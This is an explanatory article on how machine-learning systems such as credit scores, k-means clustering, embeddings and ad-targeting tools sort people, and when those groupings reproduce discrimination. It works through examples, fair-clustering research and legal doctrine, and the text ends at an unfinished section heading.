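# How machine learning groups people, and when the groupings copy or amplify discrimination

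## What does it mean for a model to group people, and for a grouping to discriminate?

Machine learning uses statistical methods to find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, and employers use it to sort job applications. In both settings, a computer compares an applicant with earlier people who have similar records, and the organisation acts on what happened to those people. Records about people also reflect how others treated them, including discrimination by race or sex. Some machine learning systems have repeated or increased that discrimination, while others have produced smaller gaps between groups than the loan officers and recruiters whose work they took over.

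### One applicant, from record to decision

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 loans that have ended. Each record lists facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, existing debts, recent missed payments and postcode. It also has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the outcome the bank wants to predict for new customers. When a woman applies for a loan, the bank knows her features but not her label.

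A learning algorithm turns the old records into a rule by adjusting a formula until its output is as close as possible to the recorded labels. In a simple version, least squares, "repaid" counts as 1 and "defaulted" as 0, and the algorithm picks the formula r that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all the records, where x is a borrower's features and y is the label. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes the best possible r, given unlimited data, as a "statistical lookup table", which here lists how often borrowers with each combination of features repaid. If 90% of borrowers with exactly the applicant's features repaid, her score is 0.90.

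No bank has unlimited data. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, so 10,000 records leave at least 99% of the table empty, and the applicant's own cell may well be empty too. The algorithm has to fill it using nearby cells, which hold borrowers who earn slightly more or live one postcode over. The model groups people in this step, because training determines which differences between them count and which the formula can ignore. Nobody at the bank may ever have written those choices down. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, calls this step induction and warns that the resulting rule is only as reliable as the examples behind it.

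To turn scores into decisions, the bank needs a threshold, the score above which it accepts an applicant. The threshold depends on how much the bank earns or loses on each loan. Suppose it earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default. Lending to someone who repays with probability p then brings in 10p − 60(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 60/70, or about 0.86. Our applicant at 0.90 gets her loan, which earns the bank 3 on average. Someone at 0.80 is refused, because the loan would cost the bank 4 on average. If the two kinds of mistake were equally expensive, the threshold would drop to one half. Banks with different gains and losses can therefore make different decisions about applicants with the same score.

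A score of 0.90 describes the set of people who resemble the applicant, not the applicant herself. Such scores are usually checked for calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a score of 0.90 is calibrated, 90% of the people who receive it should repay. Calibration doesn't show which of them will default, and a score can be calibrated for everyone together but not for each group. Suppose 100 borrowers all score 0.90, fifty from each of two groups, and 48 repay in the first group and 42 in the second. The score looks perfect overall because 90 of the 100 repaid. Yet it is too low for the first group, where 96% repaid, and too high for the second, where 84% did. If the bank had scored the second group separately, all fifty would have fallen below its threshold.

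### Learning with and without labels

The loan model uses supervised learning, because every training record includes the answer. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm receives features but no labels. A bank might use it to sort customers into five clusters based on similar spending records, without specifying what the clusters should be or what they are for. Someone at the bank then looks at the clusters and decides that one is "students" and another is "people in financial trouble".

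Clustering groups people whose features are close, while supervised learning groups people who get the same score from the formula, even if they have little else in common. For example, a young nurse with no debts and a retired carpenter with a large mortgage can both score 0.90. In both methods, the organisation judges a person by other people's records. A customer may be placed in the "financial trouble" cluster because she shops where troubled customers shop, and an applicant may get a low score because people with her features defaulted.

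### When sorting becomes discrimination

The purpose of such a system is to sort people, and most sorting is lawful, so lawyers need a separate word for the neutral kind. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses "differentiation" for the neutral act of telling people apart and "discrimination" for distinctions that are objectionable or illegal. A distinction often counts as discrimination because of its connection with a protected group, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The main US statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

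A model can single out a protected group without receiving race or sex as an input. A feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about membership of a protected group is called a proxy. Postcode is the standard example, since people of one ethnicity often live near each other. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. None of the three facts looks suspicious by itself. A company that wanted to turn away dark-skinned applicants could reject everyone who fits this description, and an algorithm could settle on the same set without anyone intending it. A model that receives the protected trait is called aware and one that does not is called blind,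 but a blind model's outputs can still discriminate.

Some groupings don't correspond to any protected trait. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch car insurers charged customers extra if their apartment number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. People in lettered apartments are not a protected group, so a law that covers only a fixed list of traits may not protect them. The two scholars argue that such pricing can still be unfair, for instance if it raises costs for people who are already poor.

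### Distaste and averages

Economists have two main explanations for why a lender or an employer would treat groups differently. Gary Becker's, from the 1950s, is distaste for members of a group, regardless of their ability. Some employers dislike dealing with the group and will pay to avoid it, by passing over a productive worker or by hiring a worse one at the same wage.

Edmund Phelps, in 1972, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, described discrimination that needs no hostility. An employer cannot observe ability directly and has only a noisy signal, such as a test score. The best guess then leans partly on the signal and partly on the average of the group the applicant comes from:

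predicted ability = w × own test score + (1 − w) × group average

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the test is. Suppose w is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The employer predicts 65 for the first and 60 for the second, a difference due entirely to their group averages. The less reliable the test, the smaller w is and the more the group average counts. With a perfect test, it would not count at all. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Employers' expectations may also help produce the group averages. Arrow pointed out that if employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to invest in skills that employers will not credit.

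A learning system is much more like the employer in Phelps's and Arrow's models, who judges applicants partly by group averages, than the one in Becker's, who dislikes a group. A training objective such as the sum of squared errors has no term for dislike. Training tends to give weight to group membership, or a proxy for it, if doing so brings predictions closer to the labels, and to leave it out otherwise. But the resemblance covers only the learning step. The textbook employer knows the true group averages, while an algorithm has only the averages in its records, which may be wrong. And if the label is itself a human decision, such as "was hired", then a past manager's distaste is part of what the algorithm has to predict, so even an accurate algorithm can pass on Becker's kind of discrimination.

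### Measuring a gap

Two rates are the main measures of how groups fare. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, such as repaying a loan. The selection rate is the share of a group that the bank or employer accepts. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer accepts 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

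In US employment, that ratio is judged by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a ratio above 0.8 that way. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.6, well below the threshold.

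The word "generally" matters because the ratio doesn't reflect the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 20 points would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred times if the employer's process favored neither group. With ten in each group, and 5 accepted from one and 3 from the other, the ratio is still 0.6, but chance alone could easily produce it, and one more acceptance in the second group would raise it to 0.8. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence by itself, but even a large difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Smaller differences can also count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

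The impact ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when nearly everyone is accepted. If an employer accepts 98 of 100 applicants from one group and 90 of 100 from another, the ratio is about 0.92, which is too high to raise concern. Yet the employer rejects applicants from the second group at five times the rate of the first.

People often call such gaps "bias", but in statistics the word means error in a consistent direction. The example in *Introduction* is a delivery forecast that is always a few hours too early. A model can be free of statistical bias and still produce a large gap between groups. Bias amplification means that the gap in the model's output is larger than the gap in some baseline, which may be the training data, the human decisions that the model replaced or the true outcomes.

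### What a gap proves, and what it leaves open

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on the protected trait itself, whether out of dislike or because the trait helps predict an outcome. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The concept of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

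The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives the case history. This Justice Department opinion is hostile to the doctrine and concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. But *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

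Under the statute, a person who complains of a disparity must also show that a particular practice causes it. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that does less harm. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that those figures alone were not enough. It reasoned that a workforce can be unbalanced for many innocent reasons, and that employers held liable for raw numbers would have little choice but to adopt quotas.

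There is a statistical reason for the same caution. If 90% of one group's applicants would repay and 80% of another's, an accurate score with a single threshold will usually accept more of the first group, even if the calculation doesn't use race. This doesn't settle whether the disparity is fair, because lower repayment may itself result from lower wages or earlier refusals of credit. *Introduction* suggests asking of any disparity whether it is justified and whether it is harmful, and uses Amazon's free same-day delivery as an example. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, the share of white residents whose neighbourhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said that it had considered cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. *Introduction* says there would have been little protest if the company had instead favoured ZIP codes ending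 in an odd digit. The actual delivery areas mattered because they followed older patterns of segregation.

Equal selection rates don't prove that a process is free of discrimination either. Suppose an employer gives a test that passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, then interviews those who passed and hires 25 from each group. The overall impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for the test alone is 0.5. If the test is unrelated to the job, capable people in the second group lost their chance at the first stage, and hiring others from their group at the second doesn't make up for that. The guidelines call the overall figure the "bottom line". When it shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't act on the separate stages, with exceptions such as when courts have already found a particular requirement unrelated to the job. This policy is about where to direct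 enforcement effort, and it doesn't show that the test is a good one.

A company can also treat groups unequally while selecting from them at equal rates. *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but picks diligently in one and carelessly in the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires 20 from each. Careful selection finds 18 qualified people in the first group, while random selection finds about 10 in the second. The selection rates don't reveal this difference, but a year later the personnel files show 90% of the first group's hires doing well against 50% of the second's, although the two pools of applicants were equally good. This can happen without malice. The company may have hired mostly from the first group in the past and so be better at judging its members. A model with far more training records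 from one group can go wrong in the same way.

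## How do algorithms sort people into clusters, and why do the clusters often follow race or sex?

*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) reports that organisations use clustering, which needs no labels, in bank lending, recruitment, staff appraisal and college admissions. The clusters can line up with race or sex even if neither is among the features, as an example with eight customers shows.

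### Eight customers, two clusters

Suppose the bank has two features for each customer: the average income in their postcode and the length of their credit history, both scaled from 0 to 10. Four customers belong to group A and four to group B, but the algorithm doesn't receive these group labels.

| Customer | Postcode income | Credit history | Final cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 7 | high |
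| A2 | 7 | 8 | high |
| A3 | 8 | 8 | high |
| A4 | 3 | 3 | low |
| B1 | 2 | 3 | low |
| B2 | 3 | 2 | low |
| B3 | 2 | 2 | low |
| B4 | 7 | 7 | high |

The last column comes from k-means, one of the most widely used clustering methods. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting centres. It then puts each person in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people now in its cluster, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes cluster.

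Say k is 2 and the algorithm starts with poorly placed centres, one on B3 at (2,2) and the other on B1 at (2,3). In the first round only B2 joins B3, and the other five join B1. The centres move to (2.5, 2) and roughly (5.8, 6). Now A4 and B1 are closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move again, to (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 7.5), and after that nobody switches.

The quantity that k-means tries to make small is the sum of squared distances from people to their cluster centres:

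cost = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ holds person i's features and cᵢ is the centre of that person's cluster. A1 at (8,7) is half a point away from (7.5, 7.5) on each feature, so A1 adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Every other customer also adds 0.5, for a total of 4. After the first round the total was about 63. Neither step can ever raise the cost, but from an unlucky start the algorithm can still settle on a poor solution. Users therefore run it many times and keep the best result. Mantuano and colleagues allowed up to 100 runs in their experiments.

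The high cluster ends up with three As and one B, and the low cluster with three Bs and one A. A4 and B4 are correctly placed based on their recorded features, even though each is in a cluster made up mostly of the other group.

### What averaging does to A4 and B4

If the bank treats every member of a cluster like its centre, A4 counts as a 2.5 on both features instead of a 3, and B4 counts as a 7.5 instead of a 7. Both move towards the majority in their cluster. This narrows the gap between the group averages from 3 points (6.5 for group A and 3.5 for group B) to 2.5 points (6.25 and 3.75). A yes-or-no decision has a much harsher effect. If the bank lends only to the high cluster, it accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio of one third.

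A cluster's average can also misstate how likely a member is to repay. Suppose that, for reasons the two features don't capture, people like A4 repay 90% of the time and people like B1, B2 and B3 repay 78% of the time. The low cluster then averages 81%, which is below the threshold of about 86% from the earlier loan example, so the bank turns all four away, although A4 would have got a loan on her own record. In the high cluster, suppose people like the three As repay 95% of the time and people like B4 repay 83%. The average is 92%, so B4 gets a loan on which the bank should expect to lose money.

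B1's problem is different, because postcode income is an average that describes her neighbours. If her own income would put her at 8 on the same scale, a bank that used it would place her at (8,3). This is closer to the high centre than to the low one (a squared distance of 20.5 against 30.5), so she would change clusters. Where people of one group live in poorer areas than their own incomes would suggest, the same error affects many of them at once.

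### Why the groups keep coming back

If we dropped postcode income, k-means would form the same two clusters from credit history, which is 7, 8, 8 and 3 for group A and 3, 2, 2 and 7 for group B.

Real data sets may have hundreds of features, most of them only weakly related to race or sex, but weak relations add up. If two groups of equal size differ on one feature by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), guessing a person's group from that feature would be right about 60% of the time. With 25 independent features that each differ by the same amount, the guess would be right about 89% of the time. (Both figures assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.) Accuracy rises because individual variations tend to cancel out over many features, while the differences between the groups accumulate.

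k-means doesn't guess anyone's group. But if nothing else in the data separates people more strongly, the split that reduces the squared distances most will run close to the line between the groups. If something else does, such as age or whether people have children, the clusters will follow that instead. So it isn't a law that clusters track race or sex, and the choice of features and their scales has a lot to do with it.

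Other methods also group people, though the groups are not usually called clusters. Nearest-neighbour matching scores an applicant by the most similar past cases. A4's three nearest neighbours are B1, B2 and B3, so her score would be averaged from three people in group B, while B4's would be averaged from three people in group A. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is postcode income above 5?", and gives everyone who ends up in the same final box, or leaf, the same prediction. That question alone would reproduce the two clusters exactly. Unlike a clustering algorithm, a tree-building algorithm selects questions to predict a label, so the leaves follow race or sex only where features correlated with race or sex also help to predict that label.

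Embeddings represent words, documents or people as lists of numbers, and software treats items with closer lists as more similar. Software can learn a word's numbers from the words that usually appear around it. An employer can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. But people may not know what any single number means, which makes it hard to find and delete the numbers that encode sex or race.

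### Taking the trait out

A lawsuit settlement let researchers see what happens when a large commercial system stops using some personal data to group people. On Facebook, an advertiser could upload a list of people, such as its customers, and the Lookalike Audiences tool would then find other users who resembled them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. Under the settlement a year later, Facebook built a second version of the tool for housing, credit and job ads, called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields.

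Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. Facebook didn't report the race of the people an ad reached, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They uploaded one source list of 10,000 Black voters and another of 10,000 white voters, and had Facebook build both kinds of audience from each. They also uploaded two test lists, one of 900,000 Black voters and one of 900,000 white voters. Facebook's ad tool estimates how many people an ad can reach, so the researchers could work out how much of a test list was in an audience by checking how far the estimate fell when they excluded that list.

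| Source list | Tool | Share of Black test list in the audience | Share of white test list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

With the Black source list, the ratio between the two test lists was 3.8 to 1 for the ordinary tool and about 5 to 1 for the Special Ad version, which was supposed to be safer. That increase was probably an accident of the particular lists. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new source lists for each race, the Special Ad version was slightly less skewed than the ordinary tool, but most of the skew remained.

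These figures are seriously limited because the race of most audience members is unknown. Facebook drew the audiences from the whole country, and most members were not in the North Carolina records. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive. Outside auditors still face this problem because Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports the age, gender and location of the people who see an ad but not their race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) therefore infers race from location.

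The evidence on gender is firmer because Facebook reported gender directly. When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people reached by ads to the Lookalike audience and 91.2% of those reached by ads to the Special Ad audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues also tried looking for people similar to a company's current staff, as a well-meaning employer might. They generated more than 12 million possible addresses at Facebook's staff email domain, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They built one Special Ad audience from these users and another from random US phone numbers, then ran the same job ad to both at the same time and with the same budget. Men made up 88% of the people the ad reached in the staff-based audience and 54% in the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second.

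The random audience matters because Facebook also decides who within an audience sees an ad, which can add its own skew. In the same random audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. Without a comparison group, it would be unclear whether part of the 88% came from this delivery step. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company removed the fields it had agreed to remove, but the remaining data were enough to find similar people. In a later experiment, *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), advertisers could still target users by their similarity to an existing group, though Meta had by then limited some targeting choices after a civil rights lawsuit.

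The same thing happens with words. Researchers can measure how male or female a word is in an embedding by drawing a line from "she" to "he" and checking where the word falls along it. By this measure "nurse" leans female, although its meaning is gender-neutral. A 2016 repair method moves every word that is supposed to be neutral to the middle of the line. A 2018 method trains the embedding to put most of the gender information in one of the numbers that represent each word, which users can then drop.

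Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained after each repair. They first removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". From the rest, they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and used k-means to sort them into two clusters. Random sorting would match the original leaning about half the time. After the first repair, the clusters matched it for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. After the second, they matched it for 85.6%, compared with 100% before.

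This happens for much the same reason as with the eight customers, where deleting one feature left the other in place. "Nurse" no longer lies nearer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the repair moved all of them together. In another test, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 of the most gendered words and used it to predict the original gender leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 89% of the time with the first repaired embedding and 97% with the second.

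These were the most extreme words in vocabularies of tens of thousands, so the figures don't apply to the average word, only to the kind that might matter in a job application. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from such cues even if it has no information about anyone's sex.

### A case where the clusters didn't follow race

In 2020 Google proposed FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts), which would have shown advertisers a user's cluster, or cohort, in place of the user's own browsing history. The browser turned the list of websites a user had visited in the past week into a short code, designed so that similar lists would often get the same code. A central server then sorted the codes into cohorts. A 2021 trial had 33,872 cohorts of at least 2,000 users each. Critics feared that a cohort number would reveal a user's race or income. Google cancelled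 the project in early 2022 without publishing a test of whether it did.

In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (2022), Berke and Calacci rebuilt the algorithm and applied it to a year of browsing records from 2017, covering about 94,000 computers in 50,000 US households whose race and income were recorded. For each week, they drew ten samples that matched the US population on race and income, for a total of 520 samples averaging about 22,000 computers each. The researchers set the minimum cohort size at 30 because the samples were far smaller than Google's trial.

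Berke and Calacci took their test from Google, which had used it to block cohorts with an unusual interest in sensitive topics. A cohort fails if a group's share of it is more than 10 percentage points above the group's share of the population. Black households made up 13% of each sample, so a cohort that was more than 23% Black would fail. Small cohorts sometimes fail by chance, so they compared the results with cohorts formed at random.

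They found no difference from chance for any racial or income group. This surprised them, because every one of these groups visited the most popular websites at different rates from the population as a whole, while a randomly chosen control group did not.

Berke and Calacci offer three explanations for the null result. The differences in browsing may be too small to shape the cohorts, which is plausible because in data covering about two million computer-weeks, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The cohorts may instead reflect interests that have little to do with race or income. Or FLoC may have been bad at clustering, in which case the result has little bearing on other systems, since an algorithm that scatters people almost at random can't track race or anything else. They add that the households had signed up for rewards such as cash prizes and may not be typical, and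 that a better algorithm could well have exposed more.

This result is compatible with the one from Facebook. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave Facebook lists of people who were all Black or all white and asked for more people like them, so race was among the strongest things the people on each list had in common. FLoC had no list to match and used only the names of the websites people had visited in one week.

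### Gaps inside a cluster

Clustering can also help look for discrimination. If a lender treats people with similar finances differently by race, then grouping applicants by their finances should reveal different denial rates by race within the clusters. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) applies this method to 2023 mortgage applications from the Chicago area, which US lenders must report to the government. In the full data, lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of white applicants.

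The three researchers used k-means to sort 99,524 applications into five clusters by income, loan size, debt relative to income, and total borrowing relative to property value. Within each cluster, they divided each racial group's approval rate by that of white applicants, each ethnic group's by that of non-Hispanic applicants, and women's by that of men. Ten of the 45 ratios were below 0.8, the cutoff in the four-fifths rule, and all ten concerned race. On average, women's approval rates were slightly higher than men's.

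The clearest case is a cluster of 15,680 applicants with an average income of $104,000 and low borrowing relative to the value of their property. Lenders denied 44.8% of the Black applicants in it and 20.3% of the white ones, so Black applicants were approved at 0.69 times the rate of white applicants. That ratio is based on 2,146 Black applicants, while seven of the ten low ratios come from groups of fewer than 130 people. The lowest, 0.25, comes from a group of 34 in which two people got a loan.

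As in the earlier hiring example, the ratio of approval rates makes a disparity look milder where approvals are common. In a cluster of heavily indebted applicants, lenders denied 84.9% of Black applicants and 76.8% of white applicants, a gap of 8 points and a ratio of 0.65. In a better-off cluster, they denied 25.0% and 9.0%, a gap twice as wide, but the ratio is 0.82 and passes.

The four financial features might still explain the gap in the $104,000 cluster, although Rathod and colleagues conclude that they can't. Members of a cluster are only similar, and with just five clusters for almost 100,000 people, the Black and white applicants in each may differ on those features, as B4 and A3 do in the eight-customer example. The data also lack credit scores, a main factor in mortgage decisions, as the researchers acknowledge. So the audit shows where to look more closely, but it can't establish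 that lenders treated equally qualified people differently.

### Building balanced clusters

If ordinary clusters follow race or sex, an algorithm can be made to form different ones. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, started this line of work with a measure called balance. For two groups, the balance of a cluster is the smaller of two ratios, As to Bs and Bs to As:

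balance = min(number of A ÷ number of B, number of B ÷ number of A)

A cluster with equal numbers from both groups has a balance of 1, and a cluster with only one group has a balance of 0. The balance of a whole clustering is the balance of its least balanced cluster. In the bank's example, both clusters have three of one group and one of the other, so the balance is one third. No clustering can be more balanced than the data as a whole. If there are twice as many men as women, the highest possible balance is 0.5. With more than two groups, a different rule can cap each group's share of a cluster. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) describes this rule as the literal generalization of balance.

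To reach a target balance, Chierichetti and colleagues first divide people into the smallest possible balanced sets, which they call fairlets. If the two groups are equally large, each fairlet is a pair with one person from each group, and the algorithm chooses the pairs so that partners are as close together as possible. It then runs an ordinary clustering method on the pairs without splitting any of them, so every cluster has equal numbers from both groups, which is a balance of 1. The algorithm requires everyone's group as an input, so a model blind to group membership could produce this kind of fair clustering only by luck.

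Balancing the clusters makes them fit the features less well. Among the eight customers, A4 can pair with a nearby B and B4 with a nearby A, but the two remaining As must pair with Bs more than 7 points away. If each cluster must have two As and two Bs, the lowest possible sum of squared distances from customers to their cluster centres rises from 4 to 78. One such grouping puts A1, A3, B2 and B4 around a centre at (6.5, 6) and the other four around (3.5, 4). A2, at (7, 8), is now in the second cluster although the first centre is much closer. If the clusters may differ in size but each must have equal numbers of As and Bs, the sum can fall slightly, to about 70.7. This puts A3 and B4 in one cluster and everyone else in the other, which satisfies the balance measure perfectly but would be of little use to a bank.

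The nearly twentyfold increase is far from typical, and is so large here because the two groups barely overlap. Mantuano and colleagues show the effect with two artificial data sets of 21 points in three groups. Balancing three clusters raised the clustering cost by about 1% when all three groups came from the same distribution, but more than tripled it when each group had its own. So balancing raises the cost more when the original clusters follow the groups more closely.

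On standard test data, recent algorithms can balance clusters with a modest increase in the distances between people and their cluster centres. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, choose the pairs and the cluster centres together instead of fixing the pairs first. On US census records with sex as the protected trait, ordinary k-means had a balance of 0.024, meaning that at least one cluster was almost entirely male or female. Their method raised the balance to 0.962, just short of the maximum of 0.969, while the total squared distance from people to their cluster centres rose by 18%. It also came close to the maximum balance on two other data sets, where this total rose by 11% and 27%. A 2019 method based on fairlets more than doubled the total on the census data.

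Mantuano and colleagues keep the two steps of k-means but add the balance requirement to the step that assigns people to centres. They tested this on about 40,000 records from a Portuguese bank, with marital status as the protected trait and ten clusters. Ordinary k-means had a balance of 0.09 and a clustering error, which measures how far people are from their centres, of 824. Their most accurate method reached a balance of 0.47, about the highest possible, with an error of 951. The 2019 fairlet method had an error of 1,525 at the same balance. Mantuano and colleagues' fastest method clusters almost 2.5 million census records in two to four seconds, with somewhat higher error.

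In *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) give a fast algorithm for fair clustering. If the number of features is fixed, the sum of squared distances from people to their cluster centers is never much more than three times that of the best possible fair clustering. The previous guarantee was about five times. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below three unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are worst-case results, and results on real data can be much better. To meet the guarantee, the algorithm may assign fractions of a person to different clusters. Assigning each person to a single cluster can then break the limits on a group's numbers in a cluster, though by no more than two people if the groups don't overlap.

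### Equal representation and equal treatment

Suppose the bank adopts the balanced clusters with a clustering cost of 78 and lends to everyone in the first cluster. It accepts two of four As and two of four Bs, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But it refuses A2, whose credit history score is 8, and accepts B2, whose score is 2. If the features predict repayment well, A2 has lost a loan for the sake of the ratio, and B2 may end up with a debt she can't repay.

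If the features are a poor guide for group B, some correction is justified, but the algorithm can't identify which people need it. It moved B2 because that was the smallest change that met the target. B1, whose income is much higher than her postcode suggests, is still in the low cluster.

Balanced clusters guarantee equal selection rates only if the bank treats everyone in a cluster the same way. In the Chicago data, lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants in the same cluster. Changing who belonged to that cluster wouldn't by itself have changed how lenders treated the applicants in it.

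Unbalanced clusters can be harmless. If an employer's applicants form one cluster of 20 women with hospital experience and another of 20 men with army experience, the balance is 0, but nobody misses an interview because of the clustering if the employer interviews all 40. In *Fair Labeled Clustering*, Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues (2022) therefore check representation for each outcome, such as "hire" or "reject", rather than for each cluster. This moves fewer people to distant clusters. It is also easier to compute, because an efficient algorithm can find the best assignment once the centres and their outcomes are fixed, whereas requiring balance in every cluster makes the problem NP-hard. Esmaeili and colleagues also defend the looser rule on practical grounds. If balancing every cluster makes the results too much worse, a company may go back to ordinary clustering and defend the disparity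 as a business necessity.

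## How does past discrimination get into the training data?

Clustering uses only features, but a model that predicts repayment or job performance also learns from labels, so past discrimination can affect it in more ways. Labels can record biased decisions, and a bank or employer may have outcomes only for the people it accepted. Features may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and the records may include too few members of a group. These faults have different effects. For example, the missing outcomes of rejected people can even make a model favour the group that faced discrimination.

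### A program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to decide which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications, and in 1979 both the program and the human assessors graded that year's applicants. They agreed 90 to 95% of the time. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson, reports that by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

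The application form had no question about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 a senior lecturer, Joe Collier, saw an administrator using the program and asked him to change one applicant's sex and ethnicity. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), Collier recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant would have got an interview only as a white man. The 18-point difference fits the penalties IEEE Spectrum reports from the later official inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for women.

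Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted the finding, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), and later offered places to three people it had turned down. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of race or sex. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) puts the figure at up to 60 non-white applicants in a single year.

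Accounts also differ on whether this was machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as training data. But the commission's report, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote, describes Franglen watching the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusting his program to match. He put in the negative weights for women and non-white applicants. A learning algorithm fitted to the same decisions could arrive at similar weights without anyone choosing them.

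The accounts also don't establish whether the program was as biased as the staff or more so. Lowry and Macpherson say it was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, but the agreement rate can't prove that. With 2,000 applicants, a disagreement rate of 5 to 10% would mean 100 to 200 people, and the rate doesn't show how many of them were women or from ethnic minorities.

The discrimination was hard to see in the school's overall figures. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to many non-white students getting in by another route, clearing, which fills leftover places after exam results. Among those admitted, 37% of non-white students and 11% of white students came through clearing.

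### How much of the bias a model picks up

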